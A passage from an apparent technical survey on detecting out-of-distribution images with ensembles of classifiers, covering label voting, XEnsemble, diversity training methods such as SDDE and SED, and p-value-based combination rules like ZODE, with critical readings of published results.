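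When predictions vary from picture to picture, it does not necessarily mean that the networks disagree. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form with geometric and floral patterns, and found that the predictions spread over many unrelated classes. Two networks could give ten rangoli pictures ten different labels and still agree on every picture.

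### Sixteen voters on digits, noise and clothing

In *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) tested a plain label vote at every threshold. They trained sixteen networks of the same small design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then tested them on new digits, random noise and pictures of clothing. The table gives the percentage of each type of input that the vote rejected.

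| Agreement threshold | Digits | Noise | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 41.6 | 94.5 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 84.3 | 99.95 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 97.6 | 100 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 99.8 | 100 |

Requiring unanimity among the sixteen networks rejected nearly all of the OOD images but only 2.6% of the digits. If each network had been as accurate as their combined vote (99.3%) and their errors had been independent, this rule would have rejected about 10% of the digits.

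The noise column shows that the assumption of random labels can fail badly. The sixteen networks reached 50% agreement on 58% of the noise images, whereas networks choosing among ten classes at random would do so on fewer than one image in a thousand. Noise was also harder to reject than clothing, although it looks much less like a digit. This is possibly because images of uniform noise all have similar statistics, so networks that favour the same class for one of them may do so for most.

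False alarms were a bigger problem on a harder task. Fentham and colleagues trained 32 ResNet-18s to sort handwritten letters and digits into 47 classes, and the combined vote was right 89.8% of the time. Requiring all 32 networks to agree led to 30% of the ordinary characters being rejected. Lowering the required agreement to 70% reduced this to 7.7%, but raised the share of characters accepted with a wrong label from 1.5% to 6.4%.

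The vote among sixteen networks also did worse than a single network trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a network to give evenly spread probabilities to deliberately altered images. With a low confidence threshold, this network rejected all of the noise and 99% of the clothing, but only 0.04% of the digits. At the same rate of false alarms, the vote missed most of the noise.

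### XEnsemble: checking the input and the output

A detector's average miss rate describes the risk reasonably well when OOD inputs arrive by accident, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. If a detector misses 0.2% of OOD images, an attacker who can submit random OOD images and see which ones it accepts will need about 500 attempts on average to get one through.

*Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) considers an adversary who wants a deployed classifier to give wrong answers. The adversary can submit OOD pictures or adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. OOD pictures can mislead it without such changes. For example, a DenseNet with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 labelled a mobile phone an airplane and an apple a bird. In the main tests, the adversary may know everything about the classifier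 but nothing about the system that protects it.

That system, XEnsemble, checks both the input and the output. The input check makes several cleaned copies of each picture. For CIFAR-10, it used a 12-degree rotation, a filter that smooths neighbouring pixels and another that averages similar patches. An ordinary picture should keep its label after these changes, while a carefully designed alteration may stop working.

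For the output check, other networks trained on the same task classify every copy, and XEnsemble compares their predictions with the protected network's. It measures the distance between two predictions as the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for fully confident predictions of different classes. In the OOD tests, XEnsemble flagged a picture unless more than half of the networks agreed.

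Wei and Liu chose the verifying networks in two steps. They first collected networks about as accurate as the protected one, then picked the team with the lowest kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The pools were:

| Training data | Protected network | Available verifying networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | ResNet-20, -32, -44, -56 and -110 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | Four Wide-ResNets |
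| ImageNet | MobileNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 |

One of their examples shows how much the choice of team can matter. A ResNet-32 and a ResNet-56 both labelled the mobile phone a dog, so a randomly chosen team containing them accepted that label by two votes to one. The team with the lowest kappa (ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56) gave three different labels, so it flagged the phone. The first team would also have flagged it if it had required unanimity.

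### Detection rates and missing false alarms

Wei and Liu tested OOD detection on 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 10,000 scenes from the LSUN collection. They compared XEnsemble with four other methods: the maximum softmax probability; ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant, which rescales the logits and slightly changes the input; Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the nearest class; and an ensemble of classifiers that each leave out some classes during training. The table shows the percentage of OOD pictures each method caught.

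| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, LSUN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 82.0 | 85.4 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| ODIN, best of three settings | 93.8 | 96.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.0 | 97.6 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Leave-out ensemble | 97.4 | 99.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| XEnsemble, random team | 99.6 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
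| XEnsemble, lowest-kappa team | 99.8 | 99.6 | about 100 | 99.6 |

XEnsemble's lead is small on CIFAR-10 and large on CIFAR-100. Wei and Liu partly attribute its better results on CIFAR-100 to the larger number of classes, which lets wrong labels spread more widely. This fits the idealised calculation, but the comparison isn't fair to the other methods. Their thresholds accept 95% of ID pictures, while XEnsemble uses its own threshold, with no matching false-alarm rate.

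XEnsemble's published detection errors also leave out false alarms. Detection error is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but the figure for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet is 0.1%, exactly half of the 0.2% miss rate. In a separate test on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the lowest-kappa team flagged 1.9% using the output check alone and about 5.6% using both checks. Counting these false alarms would raise the detection error to roughly 1% or 3%, respectively. The leave-out ensemble had an error of 3.8%, so XEnsemble would still do better, but by a much smaller margin.

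False alarms are probably more common on CIFAR-100, where the networks were only 77% to 82% accurate, but Wei and Liu did not report them separately. On ImageNet, where the networks were around 70% accurate, the best ensemble flagged 13.5% of unaltered pictures with the output check and 17.5% with both checks.

The Tiny ImageNet result raises another doubt because some of that dataset's pictures belong to CIFAR classes. Zhang and colleagues removed over a thousand pictures for this reason. XEnsemble flagged all but about 20 of the 10,000 pictures in its test. If that set had a similar overlap, the system flagged hundreds of pictures from classes it was trained on, perhaps because they looked different when shrunk to CIFAR's size.

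Wei and Liu did not compare mixed-architecture teams with same-architecture teams. Their CIFAR-10 teams combined a DenseNet with ResNets of various depths, and they had no control team of several DenseNets trained from different starting weights. Comparing the random and lowest-kappa teams does not isolate the effect of architecture either, because on CIFAR-10 they differed in only one member, a ResNet-110 in place of a ResNet-56. The gain over the other methods could come from the extra networks, the cleaned copies or the different threshold.

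The kappa values are some indirect evidence for mixing designs. The DenseNet's average kappa with the five ResNets was 0.41, compared with 0.47 between pairs of ResNets. On ImageNet, the two VGG networks had a kappa of 0.46, while pairs from different families averaged 0.32. Networks from different families therefore agreed somewhat less. But Wei and Liu calculated kappa to choose the teams, before any OOD test, so the values don't show whether these networks would also agree less on an unfamiliar object.

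### Attackers who know about the ensemble

Wei and Liu found that the defence weakened as the attacker learned more about it. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples, using only the output check and choosing teams without kappa. They counted the defence as successful if it either restored the right label or flagged the picture.

| What the attacker knew | Successful defence |
|---|---|
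| The protected network only | 96.2% |
| Also two of the five verifying networks, with a random team for each query | 84.2% |
| Also two of the five verifying networks, with a fixed team | 60.5% |
| All the networks, with a random or fixed team | 0% |

Choosing a new team of networks for each query helped against an attacker with partial knowledge but made no difference once the attacker knew the whole pool. Misleading all the networks took the attacker only 1.1 to 2.4 times as long as misleading one. Liu, Wei and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that a classifier protected by a fixed team "is just another target model". Wei and Liu suggest that a larger pool and randomised input cleaning would help, but this is a conjecture. They did not test OOD pictures sent by an attacker who knows the defence, so their near-perfect detection rates apply only to pictures chosen without regard to it.

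Later work found similar weaknesses in simple votes. Fentham and colleagues attacked their sixteen digit-recognition networks with full access to them. At the largest change they allowed, 94.5% of the altered digits received a wrong label from all sixteen networks. An attack prepared on a separate network of the same design, without access to the ensemble, reached 92.5%. A mixed-architecture ensemble might have resisted that attack better, but they didn't test one. *CARE* (2024), which covers five security datasets and twelve machine-learning models, also reports that simple ensembles do not resist attackers who adapt to the defence. It proposes training the ensemble on several kinds of attack.

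Fentham and colleagues instead gave each network a different task. Each one decides whether a picture belongs to its own set of about half the classes, and the sixteen yes-or-no answers form a code. The system accepts a picture only if its code matches that of a class or is close enough to be corrected to one. In the strictest setting, this cut the share of wrongly accepted digits in the strongest full-access attack from 94.5% to 41.1%. But it did slightly worse on ordinary OOD data, rejecting 96.1% of the clothing pictures, compared with 100% for the unanimous vote.

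Other defences train the members to disagree. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) does this on randomly altered pictures, but small alterations often leave the right label unchanged, so training can penalise members for agreeing on a correct answer. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on a method that uses unlabelled OOD examples instead. For every pair of members, that method penalises one for giving a high probability to the class the other predicts. This directly targets the look-alike problem, because it discourages a second network from also calling the wolf a dog. As with any detector fitted on OOD examples, a fair test must use datasets left out of training.

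## Choosing networks that make different detection errors

Averaging OOD scores helps when the ensemble's members miss different images. Choosing members therefore means weighing how well each network detects OOD inputs by itself against how much its errors overlap with the others'.

### Strength and independence

Suppose the scores of $M$ networks each have a variance of 1, and every pair of scores has the correlation $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $M^2$. There are $M$ variances, each equal to 1, and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r$, so

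$$v = \frac{M + M(M-1)r}{M^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{M}$$

If the scores of $M$ networks each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, their average has variance $1/M$. Liu and colleagues describe the same best case for classification, where uncorrelated errors let an ensemble reduce its members' error by a factor of $M$. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average can't fall below 0.8, however many networks are added.

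Lower variance improves detection because ID and OOD scores then overlap less. As an illustration, assume that scores follow a normal distribution on both kinds of input, with means a distance $d$ apart. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean $d$ and variance $2v$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2v}}\right)$$

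where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Detector | $d$ | $v$ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.5 | 1 | 85.6% | 55.8% |
| Five equally good networks, $r = 0.8$ | 1.5 | 0.84 | 87.6% | 50.3% |
| Five equally good networks, $r = 0.4$ | 1.5 | 0.52 | 92.9% | 33.2% |
| The first network averaged with an independent one of $d = 0.5$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 59.1% |

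These values are calculated by assuming that scores are normal and equally correlated, which real scores seldom are. Still, they show that reducing the correlation between networks can improve detection more than adding networks. At a correlation of 0.8, increasing the ensemble from five networks to infinitely many would raise AUROC only from 87.6% to 88.2%, while halving the correlation of the five to 0.4 would raise it by more than five points.

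The last row shows that averaging two networks with independent errors can do worse than using the stronger network alone. The weaker network has an AUROC of only 63.8%. Averaging it with the stronger one halves the variance but also brings the mean scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs closer together. Giving the stronger network three times the weight would raise AUROC to 86.8%, but the designer would have to know how strong each network is.

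A partner that is less correlated with the 85.6% network can be weaker and still help. In a plain average of the two, an independent partner helps if its AUROC is above about 67%. If the correlation is 0.8, the partner needs an AUROC above about 83%.

### Ways to make members differ

Designers can vary five things when they train the members:

- **Random seed.** This changes the starting weights and the order of the training data, as in a standard deep ensemble.
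- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularisation.
- **Architecture.** A designer can pick the designs by hand or automatically, as in neural ensemble search.
- **Training objective.** The Multi-Comprehension Ensemble, for example, combines networks trained with different objectives.
- **Training data.** Members can learn from different datasets or from differently altered copies of the same pictures.

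Many ensembles vary several of these at once. For example, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with CLIP models, which varies the last three.

None of these changes guarantees different predictions. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) object in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* that such methods are indirect and require many design decisions. Networks with different weights can even compute the same function. For example, reordering the filters in one layer and adjusting the next layer to match changes the weights but not the output. The alternative is to measure how much the members differ, or to add a training term that penalizes similarity between them.

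### Disagreement, kappa and score correlation

**Pairwise disagreement** is usually the share of ID pictures that one network classifies correctly and the other does not. Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly:

| | Network 2 right | Network 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 right | 860 | 40 |
| Network 1 wrong | 40 | 60 |

Their disagreement is 80/1,000, or 8%. This number depends heavily on accuracy, since two networks that are right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of pictures.

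**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement $A_e$ expected if the errors were independent:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is 0.92 and $A_e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is 0.56. Kappa would be 0 if the networks' errors were independent and 1 if they always made errors on the same inputs. Researchers can also compute kappa from the class labels themselves.

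The **correlation of OOD scores** is the $r$ in the variance formula. For the scores $U_1$ and $U_2$ of two networks,

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(U_1, U_2)}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. This correlation has to be measured separately on ID and OOD inputs. If a researcher pools them, two good detectors look correlated just because both give OOD inputs higher scores. In the normal model with $d = 1.5$, two networks with fully independent errors would have a pooled correlation of 0.36 on an equal mix of ID and OOD pictures. The ID correlation needs no OOD examples and shows whether the networks raise false alarms on the same pictures.

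Disagreement and kappa on ID labels are easier to obtain, but they don't necessarily predict whether networks make different detection errors. If two networks weren't trained on wolves, one may call a wolf a dog and the other a fox, with equally high confidence, so their labels differ but both miss the wolf. They may also both call it a dog, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.4, so that only the first misses it. Disagreement on ID pictures also comes mostly from pictures that are hard to classify, so it may be a poor guide to how the networks differ on unfamiliar objects.

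*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of members disagreeing more because they are less accurate. It compares several ways of training five ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1K. One of them, Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), pushes apart the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. ADP lowered the correlation between members' errors from 0.94 to 0.81, but raised their average error from 25.4% to 34.6%. The ensemble's error stayed at about 25%. When both ensembles used the same OOD score, ADP raised near-OOD AUROC from 75.2% to 75.8% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 85.8% to 84.0%.

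Mehrtens and colleagues tested more directly whether disagreement on the training pictures helps detection. They trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s with several diversity terms and used the confidence of the averaged prediction to distinguish CIFAR pictures from Tiny ImageNet pictures. Three of the terms (ADP, negative correlation and the χ² distance) reward different predictions on the training pictures. Their own method, Sample Diversity, rewards different predictions on images of random noise. It scales each member's logits on a noise image to length one, and the reward is largest when the resulting vectors are at right angles. The table gives the mean AUROC over three runs, in per cent.

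| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | 98.0 | 79.8 |
| ADP | 96.5 | 80.4 |
| Negative correlation | 99.3 | 72.9 |
| χ² distance | 98.3 | 83.4 |
| Sample Diversity | 98.2 | 91.9 |

None of the three diversity terms improved OOD detection consistently in the experiments by Mehrtens and colleagues, although negative correlation gave the best result on CIFAR-10 and the χ² distance helped on CIFAR-100. They draw the stronger conclusion that diversity on ID pictures harms detection. Their explanation is that CIFAR-100 networks are already unsure about many ID pictures, so ADP and negative correlation make these pictures look even more like OOD ones. Noise images let the members differ without this side effect. The 12-point gain on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the standard deviation between runs (about 2.5 points), while the change on CIFAR-10 is negligible.

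### Adding members one at a time

A designer with a pool of trained networks can choose members by greedy selection, which needs a validation set of ID and OOD pictures:

1. Rank the networks by AUROC on the validation set and start with the best one.
2. Try each remaining network as an addition, and keep the one that raises the ensemble's AUROC most.
3. Repeat until the gain is too small to tell from noise.

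An example under the normal model shows how this balances strength and independence. Suppose four candidates, A to D, have $d$ values of 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4. The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.3. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, after adding each candidate.

| Candidate | Alone | Added to A | Added to A and C | Added to A, B and C |
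|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.6 | | | |
| B | 83.9 | 86.0 | 88.6 | |
| C | 80.2 | 88.2 | | |
| D | 61.1 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 86.1 |

The procedure starts with A and then adds C. B is a stronger detector than C, but it mostly repeats A's errors. Adding B next raises the AUROC by only 0.4 points. This gain may be due to chance, because an AUROC of 88% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD validation pictures, although comparing the ensembles with and without B on the same pictures reduces the noise. Adding D makes the ensemble worse, so the search stops.

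Greedy selection takes little compute because the designer can store each network's scores and then only has to average them. With ten candidates, it tests at most 55 of the 1,023 possible ensembles. It may miss a pair of networks that help only when added together.

Choosing the team with the lowest kappa, as XEnsemble does among networks of similar accuracy, requires no OOD pictures. But kappa is based on classification errors rather than detection errors, and it is unreliable even for choosing classification teams. In tests by Liu and colleagues on adversarial ImageNet pictures, the best low-kappa team was right 95.1% of the time. A randomly chosen low-kappa team was right 89.3% of the time, less than the 92.8% of a team chosen without kappa. They recommend using kappa to discard bad teams. They also suggest starting with a large team and removing networks one at a time, each time choosing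 the one whose absence raises the ensemble's accuracy most.

The OOD pictures used for greedy selection must not come from the datasets used in the final test, as with a detector fitted on OOD examples. If a designer compares hundreds of teams on a test set, part of the winner's lead comes from luck and part from features of that dataset. For instance, the team that does best on Textures may contain networks that are good at recognising surface patterns but no better at noticing unknown animals. Splitting Textures into a validation half and a test half would remove the effect of luck, but the team could still be specialised to Textures. The score, weights and training settings must also be chosen without using the test datasets.

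Jain and colleagues set the strength of their diversity term to the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out ID data. This keeps the members accurate, but because it uses no OOD data, it cannot show which value detects OOD inputs best.

### Making members look at different parts of a picture

Dereka and colleagues' method, Saliency-Diversified Deep Ensembles (SDDE), trains ensemble members to base their predictions on different parts of each picture. A saliency map marks the regions that most affect a network's output. Dereka and colleagues found that members of ordinary deep ensembles usually agreed on more labels when their saliency maps were more similar, so they expected that making the maps less similar would make the members differ more.

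They compute the maps with GradCAM, which works on the feature maps inside a convolutional network. It weights each feature map by how strongly it affects the logit of the correct class, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values. SDDE then adds the average cosine similarity between members' maps to the usual classification loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m L_{\text{CE}}(x, y; \theta_m) + \lambda \, \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{m<l} \cos(S_m, S_l)$$

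Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\theta_m$ contains the weights of member $m$, $S_m$ is its saliency map and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Each ensemble had five members with the same architecture, which was LeNet for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

In their main results, Dereka and colleagues compare SDDE with a plain deep ensemble, but they score the two differently. The plain ensemble uses the maximum of the members' averaged probabilities, while SDDE uses the maximum of their averaged logits. They also report results for the plain ensemble with the logit score, which separates the effect of the score from that of the training. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

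| Test | Plain ensemble, probabilities | Plain ensemble, logits | SDDE, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, near | 92.45 | 93.45 | 96.24 |
| MNIST, far | 98.34 | 99.33 | 99.70 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 91.07 | 91.66 | 91.90 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.55 | 94.36 | 94.55 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 82.55 | 83.36 | 83.69 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 80.61 | 82.03 | 82.39 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 75.02 | 75.21 | 75.26 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 82.72 | 85.80 | 85.98 |

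On ImageNet's far group, 3.1 points of SDDE's 3.3-point lead come from the score. The new training adds the other 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between SDDE's three training runs. On both CIFAR datasets, it adds between 0.2 and 0.4 points. It substantially improves only near-OOD detection on MNIST, by 2.8 points.

The saliency maps did become less similar, including on OOD pictures. But the correlation between the members' classification errors hardly changed. It stayed at 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on ImageNet, and fell from 0.63 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100. Networks can evidently use different parts of a picture and still make the same mistakes, perhaps because several parts of a dog all suggest the label "dog".

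Training on OOD examples had a larger effect. Dereka and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability when given an OOD picture. A single CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached an AUROC of 94.8% on the near group, more than SDDE's five networks reached without OOD data. Five such networks reached 96.2%, with or without the saliency term. Dereka and colleagues caution that detectors trained on OOD examples may not generalise to other kinds of OOD input.

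### Disagreeing on hard training pictures

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), from 2024, trains ensemble members to differ in their predictions rather than their saliency maps. It extends Agree to Disagree (A2D), which penalises pairs of members for agreeing on unlabelled OOD images. SED applies this penalty to difficult training images instead, so it needs no OOD images.

It identifies them during training. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on picture $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the current batch, the penalty on that picture has the weight

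$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

A picture with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 when the average loss is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average falls to 0.5. The penalty therefore falls mostly on hard pictures and grows as the ensemble becomes accurate enough to identify them.

SED also saves computation by applying the penalty to one random pair of members per batch. With five members, this cut the time per pass through the training data from 585 to 53 seconds. In the main experiments, all members shared a frozen vision transformer, and only the last two layers differed.

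*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* introduces a matching OOD score, the Predictive Diversity Score (PDS). Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$\text{PDS}(x) = \sum_{k} \max_m p_{m,k}(x)$$

PDS is 1 when all members give identical probabilities, and reaches $M$ when each assigns probability 1 to a different class. Two members with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a PDS of 1.8. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the PDS is 1, the same as when both give (0.9, 0.1). Like mutual information, PDS therefore misses inputs for which all members give the same uncertain prediction.

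Each ensemble had five members and was tested on distinguishing ImageNet validation images from those in four other datasets. iNaturalist and OpenImages-O contain new classes, while ImageNet-C contains corrupted images of known classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training | Score | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, strongest | iNaturalist | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Maximum averaged probability | 61.9 | 83.5 | 95.8 | 91.1 |
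| Different hyperparameters | Maximum averaged probability | 64.2 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 92.3 |
| Different seeds | PDS | 56.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| A2D | PDS | 59.9 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 93.9 |
| SED | PDS | 68.1 | 89.4 | 97.7 | 94.1 |

PDS helped little when ensemble members differed only in their seeds, because they rarely disagreed. With SED, PDS was the best score in the table. But on new classes, SED's lead over A2D was small, and simply varying the hyperparameters brought the ordinary probability score within one to two points of SED's result.

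The SED ensembles that produced these detection results were less accurate at classification. The one that detected new classes classified 82.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 85.5% for the ensemble with different seeds. The one that detected corrupted pictures classified only 1.0% correctly, because its members chose five different classes for almost every picture. It is too inaccurate to classify pictures itself, but it could be used alongside another classifier to detect corrupted ones. Supplementary tables list 85.3% accuracy next to the same AUROCs, apparently because they combine figures from different ensembles.

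For each kind of shift, the table shows the ensemble that did best on the same test datasets the table reports, so its AUROCs are probably too high. No single SED ensemble achieved all four AUROCs. The gains were smaller with a ResNet-18 as the frozen network, where SED raised AUROC from 86.5% to 87.3% on iNaturalist and from 80.2% to 81.2% on OpenImages-O.

Increasing the ensemble from five to fifty members lowered AUROC on OpenImages-O from 94.1% to 87.8%. This may be because training pushes apart only one randomly chosen pair of members at a time, and fifty members form 1,225 pairs. Comparing ten members in each batch instead of two brought AUROC back up to 89.6%.

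Even when ensemble members are trained to disagree, the benefit depends on the detection score. Mutual information reached AUROCs of only 50% to 59% on this strongly diversified ensemble, which is surprising because PDS also measures disagreement. Average energy, which ignores disagreement, matched PDS on iNaturalist at 97.7% but reached only 90.8% on OpenImages-O.

### Cheaper members and different scores

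Recent work often looks for diversity among members that share most of their weights, which saves memory and computation but makes the members more alike. In BatchEnsemble, each member slightly rescales one shared set of weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that, with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble was more accurate than BatchEnsemble and better at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Mehrtens and colleagues had already found a large gap on CIFAR-100, where BatchEnsemble's AUROC averaged 49.7%, no better than chance, though it varied widely between runs. Adding the χ² term raised the average to 80.9%, about the level of five separate networks. A diversity term may therefore help more when members share weights than when they train separately.

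Gillis and colleagues measured how much diversity such a term can restore among heads on one shared network. The heads' predictions on ID pictures varied about 40% as much as a deep ensemble's when the term decorrelated their activations, but less than 1% as much when it only pushed their weights apart. Decorrelating the activations required an extra layer in each head, so Gillis and colleagues also tested that layer without the decorrelation term. On a ResNet-18, AUROC was between 72% and 76% without the term, compared with 86% on near-OOD data and 91% on far-OOD data with it, so the gain came from the term rather than the larger heads.

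Which pictures members should disagree on remains an open question. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses blurred training pictures. The researchers chose blur after showing altered satellite images to five separately trained networks. Strong blur raised the average mutual information from 0.023 to 0.288, while rotating the images by 90 degrees hardly affected the networks' uncertainty. They then trained heads to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. Three networks with five heads each matched or beat five separate networks on two OOD datasets, with 38% fewer parameters. But blurring a picture of a known class does not put it in a new class, so this training may teach the detector to flag poor image quality.

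Designers can also get different detection errors from the same network by scoring inputs in more than one way. Scores based on logits and scores based on distances between features use different information, so the two detectors can miss different pictures. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scoring methods and reports better detection than the methods achieve separately.

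## Setting a threshold when scores differ in scale

Averaging the members' OOD scores works only if the scores are on a similar scale, and those of different architectures usually aren't. Suppose a ResNet's energies on ID images have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, while a transformer's have a mean of −30 and a standard deviation of 8. An OOD image gets −4 from the ResNet, three standard deviations above the mean, and −38 from the transformer, one below it. The average is −21, compared with −20 for a typical ID image, so the OOD image looks slightly more in-distribution than a typical ID image despite its high ResNet score.

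Nearest-neighbour distances have the same problem. The distance between two feature vectors of length one is at most 2, but one network may place images of the same class close together while another spreads them out. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) attribute such differences to the architecture, the training data and the choice of score.

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean of each member's ID scores from its score and divide by their standard deviation. The two energies above then become +3 and −1, and their average of +1 is at least mildly suspicious. This corrects the centre and spread of the scores but not their shape, so a value of +3 may be rare for one network and fairly common for another whose ID scores have a long upper tail.

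### From a score to a p-value

Ranking removes differences in shape as well. The designer sets aside $n$ ID images that the networks did not train on, called the calibration set, and computes every member's score $U_m$ on them. The p-value of a new picture $x$ for member $m$ is

$$p_m(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : U_m(x_i) \ge U_m(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration images. If 14 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new picture, its p-value is 15/1,000, or 0.015. A low p-value means that few ID images get such a suspicious score from this network.

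A new ID picture is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its p-value is 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. For one network, flagging every picture with a p-value up to 0.05 is the same as using the usual threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The calibration images must be new to the networks because training images usually get less suspicious scores, so ranking against them would make ordinary new pictures seem more suspicious than they are.

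*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. The true rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 999 calibration images, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate usually lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 99 images, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. A small calibration set also can't produce very low p-values, since the lowest possible value with $n$ images is $1/(n+1)$.

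Dadalto and colleagues compared ways of putting scores on a common scale, using 14 OOD scores computed from one ImageNet ResNet-50. Over eight OOD datasets, the mean AUROC was 89.1% when they averaged scores rescaled by their minimum and maximum, and 89.3% when they averaged either standardised scores or p-values. The best single score reached 88.4%. The choice of scale hardly mattered for ranking pictures. The main advantage of p-values is that their distribution on ID pictures is known, which helps in setting the threshold. Scores from different architectures might be harder to combine than these 14 scores from a single network, but Dadalto and colleagues didn't test that in this experiment.

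### How false alarms accumulate

Once every member has its own p-value, a simple rule is to flag a picture if any member's p-value is 0.05 or less. This catches a picture that only one network scores as unusual, but false alarms accumulate, as they do when a label vote must be unanimous. If false alarms are independent, $M$ members flag a share $1 - 0.95^M$ of ID inputs, which is 22.6% for five members and 30.2% for seven.

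The Bonferroni rule corrects for this by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$ by the number of members. For five members and a rate of 5%, it flags a picture only if some p-value is 0.01 or less. The total false-alarm rate then can't exceed 5%, the sum of the five members' 1% rates, whether or not their false alarms overlap. However, the rule would not flag a picture that gets a p-value of 0.02 from all five networks, although together those p-values may be strong evidence that the picture is out-of-distribution.

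### ZODE and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, take account of such moderate evidence. Their method, Zoo-based OOD Detection Enhancement (ZODE), uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which statisticians developed in 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. ZODE works as follows:

1. Compute every member's score on the calibration images and store the results.
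2. Score the new picture with every member and convert each score to a p-value.
3. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, so that $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest.
4. Give $p_{(k)}$ the limit $k\alpha/M$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate.
5. Flag the picture if any p-value is at or below its limit.

Here is an example with five members and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
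|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | No |

The second p-value triggers the alarm. The Bonferroni rule would accept this picture because no p-value is as low as 0.01, and a majority vote would accept it because only two of the five members have a p-value below 0.05. ZODE also shows which members caused the alarm, here the two with the lowest p-values.

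The same rule can produce an OOD score instead of a yes-or-no answer:

$$s(x) = \min_k \frac{M}{k}\, p_{(k)}(x)$$

This is Simes' method, and a lower value is more suspicious. In the example, the five terms are 0.075, 0.045, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.7, so the score is 0.045. The detector flags the picture if the permitted false-alarm rate is at least 4.5%.

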